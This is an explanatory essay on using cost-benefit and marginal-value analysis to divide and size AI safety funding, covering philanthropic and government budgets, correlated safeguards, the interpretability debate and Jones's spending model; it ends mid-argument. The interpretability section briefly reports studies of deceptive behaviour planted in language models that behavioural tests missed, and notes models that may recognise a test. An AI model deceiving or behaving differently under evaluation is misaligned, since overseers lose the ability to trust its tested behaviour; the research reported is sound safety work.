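# Cost-benefit analysis and the allocation of AI safety effort

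## What cost-benefit analysis is and what AI safety effort consists of

Suppose an AI company, or a charity that funds AI safety work, has $10 million left in its budget. It could spend the money on more testing of new models, more research on making models do what their developers intend, or better security against model theft. Each could use the whole sum, so fully funding one would leave nothing for the other two. Cost-benefit analysis is one way to choose. The analyst lists the gains and losses of each option, puts them all on one scale, usually money, and recommends the option whose gains exceed its losses by the most. Governments have long used it for dams, roads and pollution rules. People disagree about how well it suits AI safety, partly because they want to use it for different purposes.

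### The kinds of safety measure

A safety measure is anything people do to lower the chance or severity of harm from AI. Testing means probing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's science department, tests leading systems before their public release, tells policymakers what the systems can do, and funds research into remedies. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment research as the effort to steer advanced systems so that they reliably act as people intend. Security means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from a model, and keeping the model inside the systems where its developer put it.

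Other measures make the model's surroundings harder to damage without changing the model. The package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will look for weak points in critical computer systems. The Budget that followed also included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents (systems that act over many steps with little supervision), according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Legal rules and delays are also safety measures, though they may not appear in any safety budget.

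These measures are hard to compare in value because they lower risk in such different ways. A test produces information, which lowers risk only if the developer then fixes the model or holds it back. Research may take several years to produce benefits, or may never produce any. A rule that makes a developer wait a month costs the government some salaries and the developer a month of sales, so government spending is a poor measure of the rule's full cost.

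### What is scarce, and who allocates it

Developers divide their staff and computers between safety work and everything else. Philanthropic funders choose among applicants and sometimes start new organisations. Governments fund public institutes and write regulations.

AI safety work is often limited by a shortage of people rather than money. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the leader of AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, says staff time is the main constraint on the work and there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The organisation still expects to turn down many good proposals. The staff shortage is worse in governments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who can test AI models could easily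 earn more in the private sector, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

Computing power is a separate constraint, because chip time used for safety research or testing (safety compute) is not available for building a stronger model or serving customers. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British fund for outside alignment research. It called independent research essential but argued that the leading developers are uniquely placed to do work that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports. A developer has an interest in that claim, but outside researchers do seem to be short of computing power, since Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

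Testers also have limited time before a model is released, and policymakers are deciding how much government reviewers get. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 tells federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A House bill of 10 November would require a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would also let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

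Legislators' attention is also limited. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centres, the safety of the most advanced models, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security as subjects that the Congress elected in November 2026 will probably take up. Which committees will handle AI is also unsettled. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

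Money is the best-documented part of AI safety effort, though the records are patchy. For philanthropy, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders and was updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a funding platform. For the United States, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the plans for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

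| Budget | Period | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | over $1 billion | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| Thirteen philanthropic funders | 2025 | about $566 million | Sum of the listed amounts, many of them best guesses, with some double counting | Manifund |
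| Thirteen philanthropic funders | 2026, expected | about $1.85 billion | The same | Manifund |
| UK AI Security Institute | each financial year | £66 million | The institute's budget | AI Security Institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | announced October 2026 | £120 million | Additional investment, with no yearly breakdown | HM Treasury |
| Alignment Project, a fund that the UK institute leads | February 2026 | over £27 million | Pooled public and private money for some 60 research projects | Department for Science, Innovation & Technology |
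| CAISI | fiscal 2026 | $10 million | The centre's funding, level with the two years before | FedScoop |
| CAISI | fiscal 2027, requested | $28 million | The administration's request to Congress | Gates and Szakal |

These totals are uncertain. For 2025, Manifund credits Coefficient Giving with $409 million, $58 million more than Coefficient Giving's own figure, because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two whole funds. The 2026 total is even less certain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising a list of AI grants, but it had not published the list by 1 November. The total also includes $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss funder whose stated ceiling covers all its causes, not just AI.

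The American figures depend just as much on what one counts. Members of the House, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put NIST's AI research and measurement work at $55 million, of which CAISI gets $10 million. Either figure could fairly be called federal spending on AI testing. CAISI's funding may grow. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill to establish CAISI in law, said at the July hearing that the centre would need close to $100 million a year. By late November a House bill he co-wrote proposed that amount for 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), but the bill had not yet become law.

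Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is sixteen times CAISI's 2026 funding, a difference large enough to hold even though the figures are untidy. The table leaves out what developers spend on safety inside their own companies, so its total does not measure the whole effort.

### The terms of the method

The French engineer Jules Dupuit worked out the core of cost-benefit analysis in the 1840s, when he wanted to know what a bridge was worth to the public. He proposed adding up the most that each user would pay for it and comparing the total with the cost of building and upkeep. This maximum, called willingness to pay, is still the usual measure of benefit. Analysts infer it from surveys or from behaviour, for instance from the extra wage that people demand for dangerous work. Both methods have known faults, since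 people misreport their preferences in surveys and the rich can pay more than the poor for the same thing.

Applied to the risk of death, willingness to pay yields the value of a statistical life. Say that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to be rid of a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would on average prevent one death among them, though no one could say whose. Dividing the payment by the cut in risk gives the same figure:

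$$\text{value of a statistical life} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

The US government generally values a statistical life at about $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school. Analysts multiply this figure by the reduction in a person's risk of death to estimate what the reduction is worth to that person. Removing a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000.

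This number is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. The evidence behind it comes mostly from small risks, and the multiplication becomes less reliable as the risk grows because people cannot pay more than they have. Even $100,000 is more than a year of average American output per person, which Gilson puts at around $86,000.

Costs and benefits also fall in different years. Discounting converts them to a common date by shrinking later amounts. If a project brings benefits $B_t$ and costs $C_t$ in year $t$, and the yearly discount rate is $r$, its net present value is

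$$\text{NPV} = \sum_{t} \frac{B_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

A benefit of $1 million that arrives in fifty years is worth about $228,000 today at a discount rate of 3 percent and about $34,000 at 7 percent. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a slow research programme passes a cost-benefit test, and economists disagree about which rate is right. There are also reasons besides impatience to prefer early money. Coefficient Giving holds that funds today are worth more to its field than funds in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

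Cost-effectiveness analysis is less demanding than cost-benefit analysis because someone has already chosen the goal, and the analyst only looks for the cheapest way to reach it. If a developer has decided to prevent outsiders from copying its models, the analyst can compare two security plans by their cost and chance of success without putting a dollar value on a stolen model. The method does not assess whether the goal was worth choosing.

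Either kind of analysis goes wrong if the analyst uses average value for a choice that depends on marginal value, which is what the next unit of money, labour or computing power adds. A testing team that has found 20 serious flaws for $10 million has spent an average of $500,000 on each. If the easy ones are gone, another $1 million might turn up a single flaw, which is half the average return. Marginal value can also exceed the average, as when a small team has just bought the equipment it needs and every further dollar does more than the last. An extra $10 million would double CAISI's budget and add about 1 percent to Coefficient Giving's, but where the money would do more good depends on whether CAISI could find the people to hire.

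The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If a government institute hires a researcher away from a company's safety team, the institute pays a salary, but the world also loses the work the researcher would have done at the company. When skilled people are scarcer than money, that lost work can be worth more than the salary.

### Three questions

People who argue about cost-benefit analysis and AI safety are often answering different questions:

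- How should someone divide a fixed safety budget?
- How large should that budget be?
- Should a given commitment be on the scale at all?

A funder with $1 billion for AI safety must decide how to divide it. All the options serve roughly the same end, so the funder needs a common measure of how much each would reduce the risk, but does not need to put a dollar value on a life. Cost-effectiveness analysis may therefore be enough.

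Setting the size of the budget means comparing safety with other things people value, such as hospitals, profits or the benefits of faster progress in AI. This comparison uses money as a common scale and the value of a statistical life. Congress faces a small version of this decision when it chooses between $10 million, $28 million and $100 million for CAISI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled a very large version, for the whole United States.

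Cost estimates alone cannot settle whether a commitment should be weighed in a cost-benefit analysis, because that depends on what kind of commitment it is. For example, a developer's promise never to release a model without testing it may seem to one person a policy to keep only while its benefits exceed its costs, and to another an obligation to the public, which people can debate as right or wrong but should not price. The philosopher Mark Sagoff and the policy scholar Steven Kelman regarded certain commitments in environmental and safety policy as obligations of this second kind.

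Any combination of answers to these questions is possible. A funder might rank its grants by marginal value and still believe that no amount of money would justify releasing an untested model. A finance ministry might use cost-benefit analysis to set a safety institute's budget, then let the institute's scientists divide the money by their own judgement.

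## Dividing a fixed budget by marginal value

Suppose a charity supports two AI safety programmes, and the last $1 million it gives the first prevents less harm than the same sum would prevent in the second. Moving that million would prevent more harm at no extra cost. This is the strongest argument for marginal valuation, and it assumes only that the charity cares more about how much harm its money prevents than about which programme prevents it. If the charity refuses to move the money, it accepts harm it could have avoided, and it should be able to explain what it gets in exchange.

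The charity can keep moving money to the programme where the last dollar prevents more harm. Most programmes do their most useful work first, so the return on the last dollar rises in the programme that loses money and falls in the one that gains it. Once the last dollar prevents the same amount of harm in both, moving more money doesn't help.

### The rule of equal marginal returns

Let $A(x)$ be the risk reduction that programme A produces with $x$ million dollars, $B(y)$ the risk reduction that programme B produces with $y$ million, and $M$ the whole budget. The charity wants the largest possible value of $A(x) + B(M-x)$. At the maximum, a small change in $x$ makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

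$$A'(x) - B'(M-x) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A'(x) = B'(y) = \lambda$$

The shared return $\lambda$ is the value that one more million in the budget would add. If returns diminish, a third programme whose first dollar yields value at a rate below $\lambda$ should get nothing.

Take an invented case with a budget of $30 million. Programme A yields $10\ln(1+x/10)$ units of risk reduction and programme B yields $6\ln(1+y/5)$. The logarithms make each extra million worth less than the one before. The marginal returns are

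$$A'(x) = \frac{10}{10+x}, \qquad B'(y) = \frac{6}{5+y}$$

Setting the marginal values equal gives $y = 1 + 0.6x$. Since $x + y = 30$, A gets about $18.1 million and B about $11.9 million. The last million in each yields about 0.36 units.

| Split | To A ($ million) | To B ($ million) | Risk reduction (units) | Loss against the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 18.1 | 11.9 | 17.6 | none |
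| Equal | 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 1% |
| Best split for a charity that thinks A is twice as good as it is | 24.6 | 5.4 | 16.8 | 5% |
| All to A | 30 | 0 | 13.9 | 21% |
| All to B | 0 | 30 | 11.7 | 34% |

B's return starts higher than A's, at 1.2 units per million dollars against 1.0, but B ends up with less money because its return falls faster. Once B has received $1 million, its return is no higher than A's, and about 62 cents of each further dollar should go to A. A charity that gave everything to B because of its higher starting return would get the worst result in the table.

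The equal split is almost as good as the best one. At $15 million each, the last million produces 0.4 units in A and 0.3 in B, and moving about $3 million from B to A would give the best split. A charity that overrates A by a factor of two loses only 5 percent. Precise estimates matter little here because both programmes are worth funding and their returns fall smoothly.

The split matters much more when one programme is nearly useless. If B produced a tenth of what the formula gives, the best plan would be to put everything into A, which would produce 13.9 units, compared with only 10.0 from an equal split. A charity with limited time for analysis should therefore prioritise finding the programmes that do almost nothing over working out exact shares for the good ones.

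### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody has curves like these for real safety programmes. A common substitute breaks marginal value into three factors that are easier to guess one at a time. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources), Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted. Importance is the good done by solving one percent of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people solve by adding one percent to the resources. Neglectedness is the percentage that one extra dollar adds to those resources. When one multiplies the three, the middle units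 cancel:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

Suppose that solving one percent of a security problem is worth 5 units, and that a one percent increase in resources solves 0.1 percent of the problem. If the field spends $20 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 5 percent increase, which solves 0.5 percent of the problem and is worth 2.5 units. If the field spends $200 million a year, the same $1 million is a 0.5 percent increase and is worth 0.25 units.

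The tenfold drop assumes that one percent more resources solves the same share of the problem whether the field is small or large. This holds when returns are logarithmic. It can fail badly in a field that has little money because nobody knows how to spend it, or in a young field where newcomers make the existing staff more productive. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection seems right as a warning against relying on neglectedness without the other two factors. Multiplying the factors introduces no error of its own, so an overestimate has to come from a bad guess about one of the three.

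*Evaluation Frameworks* points out that the three factors matter to donors only as a proxy for marginal impact. A donor who can estimate the effect of the next dollar directly should do so. In practice, the factors help most in choosing between fields, such as biosecurity and AI testing. They help much less in comparing applications from two testing teams, because both teams work on the same problem in an equally crowded field and differ mainly in quality.

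The three factors also do not account for whether someone else would have done the work anyway. In *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder use a similar product for lasting changes to the world. One factor, contingency, is the fraction of a change's duration that would not have occurred without the action. If a safety technique stays in use for decades but another laboratory would have found it a year later, its contingency is low.

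### How the funders choose

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to applying the textbook rule. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators gave each application a marginal utility function, a curve for the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. They adjusted their curves as they talked to each other. Tallinn set further curves for how far to defer to each evaluator, and could adjust the final amounts. The algorithm behind an earlier round took the evaluators in turn and handed out money according to each one's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

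The estimates substantially changed how much money was recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. It had set aside $2 million to $4 million for three evaluators focused on AI and freedom, who recommended $13.99 million. Three others, focused on fairness, had the same allowance and recommended $1.8 million. If the allowances had been strict, money would have stayed in one pot while better uses went unfunded in another, which would have broken the rule. For 2026, the fund again plans $2 million to $4 million for each of these groups, and has added separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare with allowances of the same size. The fund wants to diversify what it funds, and separate pots are a reasonable way to do that, but they equalise returns only if Tallinn moves money between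 them afterwards.

The curves are judgements. The six evaluators on the main track recommended $1.42 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, while the freedom evaluators recommended $77,000. The gap may come partly from disagreement and partly from the turn-taking, since an evaluator has little reason to add money once others have met a group's needs.

A simpler version of the process is spreading. *Closing the LTFF*, a notice by a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made AI safety grants since 2017, says that most of the fund's remaining money will go through a new scheme called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and donors choose whose rankings to follow and in what proportion. The first round is expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million. A ranking is quicker to produce than a set of curves, but on its own it does not show how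 much the top project should receive before money goes to the next one.

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) lists the kinds of project that the Long-Term Future Fund would pay for at several levels of fundraising. Each level contains only projects that the fund's managers would probably have turned down with less money. Donors could therefore see what an extra gift was likely to buy more clearly than they could from a list of the fund's best grants.

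Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, relies on judgement rather than a formula. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists six considerations: the project's route to lowering catastrophic risk, the applicant's record, the applicant's strategic judgement, the project's own risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Staff weigh these "holistically" and fund whatever clears a general bar, with no set number of grants. This bar plays the role of $\lambda$. But because the criteria have no published weights, an applicant cannot tell how close a rejected project came to the bar, and an outsider cannot check whether staff applied the same bar to research as to advocacy.

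A Coefficient Giving recruitment post of May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, shows more clearly how the bar is used. A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million, and asked why they were still short of money. According to the reply, some organisations wanted a wider range of donors, some were waiting for someone to investigate them, and some could do good with more money, but less good than Coefficient Giving's "ROI bar on the current margin" required. The last reason follows from the rule, because a grant that does some good is still a mistake if the money would do more elsewhere.

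The waiting list is a different matter. The post estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. When staff time is scarce as well as money, a test of value per dollar is incomplete. If an extra hour of staff time is worth $\mu$ and an extra dollar is worth $\lambda$, a grant deserves funding only when

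$$\text{benefit} > \lambda \times \text{dollars} + \mu \times \text{hours}$$

A high $\mu$ favours large grants and simple renewals. Yet Coefficient Giving has shifted towards finding founders for new projects, which by its own account takes far more staff time per dollar. That makes sense only if it expects those projects to do much more good than the applications it already receives. It has also found a cheap way to add hours: according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, junior fellows from the MATS training programme will help investigate grants for a team that gave out more than $150 million in 2025.

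*Closing the LTFF*, a manager's announcement of the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, disputes that a shortage of evaluation hours is the largest obstacle to spending billions well. It argues that the field has more need of people who notice important considerations that others have missed. Both diagnoses may be partly right, but more hours will not help a team that keeps missing those considerations.

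### Measures that depend on one another

The two-programme example assumes that A's effect does not depend on how much money B gets. This is often untrue of safety measures, because some are useless alone. If tests find half of a model's serious flaws and the developer fixes a tenth of those, only 5 percent of the flaws are removed. Improving the tests to find 60 percent of the flaws would raise this to 6 percent, while doubling the share that the developer fixes would raise it to 10 percent. The next dollar should therefore go to fixing flaws, even if the testing team is excellent.

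If neither step exists, the simple rule fails altogether. The first dollar for testing achieves nothing because nobody will act on the results, and the first dollar for repairs achieves nothing because nobody has found any flaws. Neither programme gets money, though funding both might be the best use of the budget. The remedy is to evaluate them as one programme, then divide its money between testing and repairs. Policy research and advocacy can have the same relationship, since a proposal that nobody takes to legislators will not become law.

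Other measures look like separate protections but fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time, with a disaster only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard, so the money spent on the other nine is wasted.

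The marginal value of a safeguard therefore depends on how it performs in the cases that defeat everything else:

$$\text{fall in risk} = P(\text{the others fail}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{it fails} \mid \text{the others fail})\bigr)$$

Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10 percent of the time, in exactly the same cases, does not reduce the risk. Adding one that fails 40 percent of the time, but independently of the first, cuts the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Ranking the two additions by their individual failure rates would therefore favour the one that adds nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques whose weaknesses differ from those of the rest, even if they fail more often on their own.

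Dung and Mai also checked seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing to see how much their weaknesses overlap. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, with notable variation. One of the seven is developers' unwillingness to accept the performance a technique sacrifices, which could defeat several good techniques at once. Because the analysis is theoretical, it supports seeking diverse techniques more than it supports any particular figure. Diversity can also cost money. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, differs sharply from current training methods, and Dung and Mai think only substantial experiments can show whether developers could combine the two.

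### Start-up costs, timing and learning

A new organisation has to hire people, find an office and perhaps buy computers before it prevents any harm. A funder who looks only at what the first dollar achieves will never start it. The funder can avoid this problem by comparing two complete plans, one with the new organisation and one without it.

Funding a third programme that costs $10 million, and produces nothing with less, would leave $20 million of the $30 million budget for A and B. Their best combined result would fall from 17.6 units to 13.6, so the third programme is worth funding if it yields more than about 4.0 units. Multiplying $10 million by the current marginal return gives a threshold of 3.6 units, which is too low because each further dollar cut from A and B would have produced more than the last. This quick estimate is close enough for small projects, but large ones need the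 fuller comparison.

*Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave about a quarter of their remaining money to a new Transformative AI Fund, because a fund with no money would have to raise some before it could commit to any grants.

Ignoring the effect of delay causes a different error. Suppose a research project takes several years and is worth 20 units if it finishes before dangerous systems arrive, and nothing otherwise. If it starts now, it has a 60 percent chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 12 units. If it starts in two years, the chance falls to 30 percent and the expected value to 6. A testing programme at the same price is worth 14 units whenever it starts. If a funder can pay for one now and the other in two years, picking the more valuable option now means testing first, for a total of 14 + 6 = 20 units. Research first gives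 12 + 14 = 26. To find the better order, the funder has to compare what each project loses by waiting.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a developer's computing power. In its model, the developer divides computing power so that the marginal value of safety work equals that of customer service. Part of the value of safety work comes from the danger still ahead, so under the model's baseline assumptions, the best plan has a higher ratio of safety work to customer service early on than later.

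The last repair concerns work whose main product is knowledge. Imagine a funder with $10 million and two options, each with constant returns for simplicity. The safe one yields 0.4 units per million. The speculative one has a 20 percent chance of yielding 1 unit per million and otherwise yields nothing, so on average it is worth only half as much. The funder would seem to have no reason to touch it. But suppose a $1 million trial would reveal whether the speculative option works. The funder can run the trial and put the remaining $9 million wherever the result points:

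$$0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times (9 \times 0.4) = 4.68$$

Without the trial, the best available result is 4 units. The trial itself prevents no harm, and the option it tests looks bad on average, but the trial is still worth buying because a good result would change where the rest of the money goes. If the funder would choose the safe option whatever the result, the trial would be worth nothing.

Coefficient Giving's governance programme typically gives an organisation a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a possible larger renewal once there is evidence of success. This approach works only where evidence can arrive before the renewal decision. A testing team can show the flaws it found, but a funder may never learn whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely.

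### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the patterns inside a model's network represent and how they combine to produce an answer. Its supporters hope to catch dangerous reasoning that does not show in the model's behaviour. The research is slow and expensive, and nearly every difficulty with the simple rule applies to it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability by researchers in the field, lists the diversion of resources as one of the field's risks. Training one kind of analysis tool on a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) can take thousands of hours of chip time, and the leading models are far larger. The same money and people could strengthen safety training or checks on model behaviour, which may lower risk sooner. Barez and colleagues want investors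 to estimate the marginal safety improvement relative to other uses of the same resources before making large investments. They also advise spreading money across interpretability, behavioural testing, monitoring, technical governance and other fields.

The survey describes researchers who built AI agents to audit other models and found that current interpretability tools gave these agents no clear gain. This is close to a direct measurement of marginal value, because the agents could already test behaviour without the tools. The result is poor for current tools, but it doesn't show what better ones would add.

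Other evidence favours interpretability tools. In experiments the survey cites, standard behavioural tests missed deceptive behaviour that researchers had planted in language models, and a later team detected it from the models' internal activity. By Dung and Mai's reasoning, a method that works where the usual tests fail can be valuable even if it is unreliable overall. But planted deception may be easier to detect than natural cases, since the researchers knew what they were looking for. Barez and colleagues themselves expect interpretability to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

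Defenders of long-run research object to judging it by its present uses. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for trying to understand neural networks fully, against colleagues who have turned to quicker and more practical methods. Its author thinks such understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model, and points to progress towards simpler and more faithful descriptions of small mechanisms. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, presents current work as a foundation for later goals. His team was concentrating on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, because those goals depended on solving it. A funder who counted only the harm prevented this year would give such work almost no value, and would leave later research without the results it needs.

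Timing strengthens the reply. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can change the order in which they build things. He runs Anthropic, an AI company that does a lot of interpretability research, so he is not a neutral judge, but his point about order is sound. If fully explaining a model takes years, a funder who waits for visible benefits may start too late.

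*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford researcher, lists cases in which interpretability led to improvements, including a better image classifier in 2013 and better designs for language and vision models. These examples rebut the claim that the research never leads anywhere, but most of them made models more capable, not necessarily safer. A safety funder would need further argument to count greater capability as a benefit.

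The best version of the reply accepts the rule of equal marginal returns but disputes the estimate of marginal value used to apply it. A fair estimate has to include later uses of the research, the losses from delay and the value of what researchers learn. Barez and colleagues ask for an estimate without limiting it to one year, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ on how much time is left, whether behavioural tests will keep working on models that may recognise a test, and whether the tools can keep up with the size of the models. The record on the last question is mixed. The survey describes how three successive teams explained what small networks had learned about one family of mathematical operations, with each later team finding the earlier accounts incomplete. This is real progress, but the networks were vastly simpler than any commercial model.

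Nobody can reliably estimate the payoff from funding interpretability research, but a funder can work out how much the funding must raise the chance of success to be worthwhile. Suppose $10 million of behavioural testing would prevent 2 units of harm, and a mature science of interpretability would prevent 40. Spending the $10 million on interpretability instead is better only if it raises the chance of reaching that science in time by more than 5 percentage points. That is a demanding condition for a field that already has several large teams. A small group with a new approach to the main obstacle might meet it with much less money. A funder who doubts either claim can pay for a first stage and agree in advance on the result that would justify a second, such as a tool that helps auditors find planted deception that behavioural tests alone would miss.

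## How much a society should spend on reducing AI risk

The rule of equal marginal returns takes the budget as given. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its gross domestic product every year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, even if it cares only about people now alive. One percent is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson. That is over 160 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects thirteen philanthropic funders to give in 2026.

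The equations behind this conclusion appear to contain a mistake, because they compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. With the cost corrected, the best budget under Jones's central assumptions is zero. Large budgets still make sense if the risk is several times higher than he assumes, or if the first few billion dollars reduce it much more than they do in his equations.

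### The Covid comparison

Jones, who had earlier modelled how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth, compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic's mortality rate was around 0.3 percent, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3 percent, so Jones suggests that spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

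At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000 to each person. Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person, so losing that much was worthwhile if it removed roughly a ninth of the risk. That is a small share, but the comparison doesn't show that Americans reduced the risk by that much or that they chose the right amount. Jones says there is little sense that 4 percent was optimal and notes that the pandemic was short.

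The two risks also differ in who benefits from the spending. Chevalier (2025), commenting on Jones's work in *Existential AI risk*, points out that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. Preventing extinction protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing. The sacrifices of 2020 are therefore better evidence of what people will give up for their own safety than of what they will give up for everyone's.

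### One person, one period

The model has one representative person and one period of danger, which lasts ten years in the central case. The person has income $y$, spends $x$ of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. If the person survives, the remaining years are worth $V$, and $\beta$ discounts them to the present. The person chooses $x$ to make this sum as large as possible:

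$$u(y-x) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

Another dollar of safety spending means a dollar less of consumption. The loss is $u'(c)$, the marginal utility of consumption. The gain is a slightly better chance of having the future. At the best level the two are equal, just as the charity's marginal returns were:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ turns this into a statement about shares. Let $s$ be the share of income that goes to safety. Then

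$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \underbrace{\eta}_{\text{effectiveness}} \times \underbrace{\delta(x)}_{\text{risk}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}}$$

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The risk is the remaining chance of extinction, and he takes 1 percent as a benchmark. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent.

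In his July 2025 slides, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent by assuming an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. This isn't independent support for the figure, because he made one guess ten times larger and the other ten times smaller. His open questions include the evidence on how well such spending works.

The full calculation needs a curve that shows how the risk responds to money. Jones assumes that half of the 1 percent risk is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and each further year's GDP would halve what remained. If $g$ is the total amount spent, measured in years of GDP, the central case is

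$$\delta = 0.5\% + 0.5\% \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{g}$$

The risk is 1 percent with no spending, 0.75 percent after one year's GDP and 0.625 percent after two.

With these inputs, the best budget in the March 2025 draft is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or very hard to reduce.

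### Ten years of spending at the price of one

These budgets are larger than the inputs justify. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and, in the central case, cut risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person.

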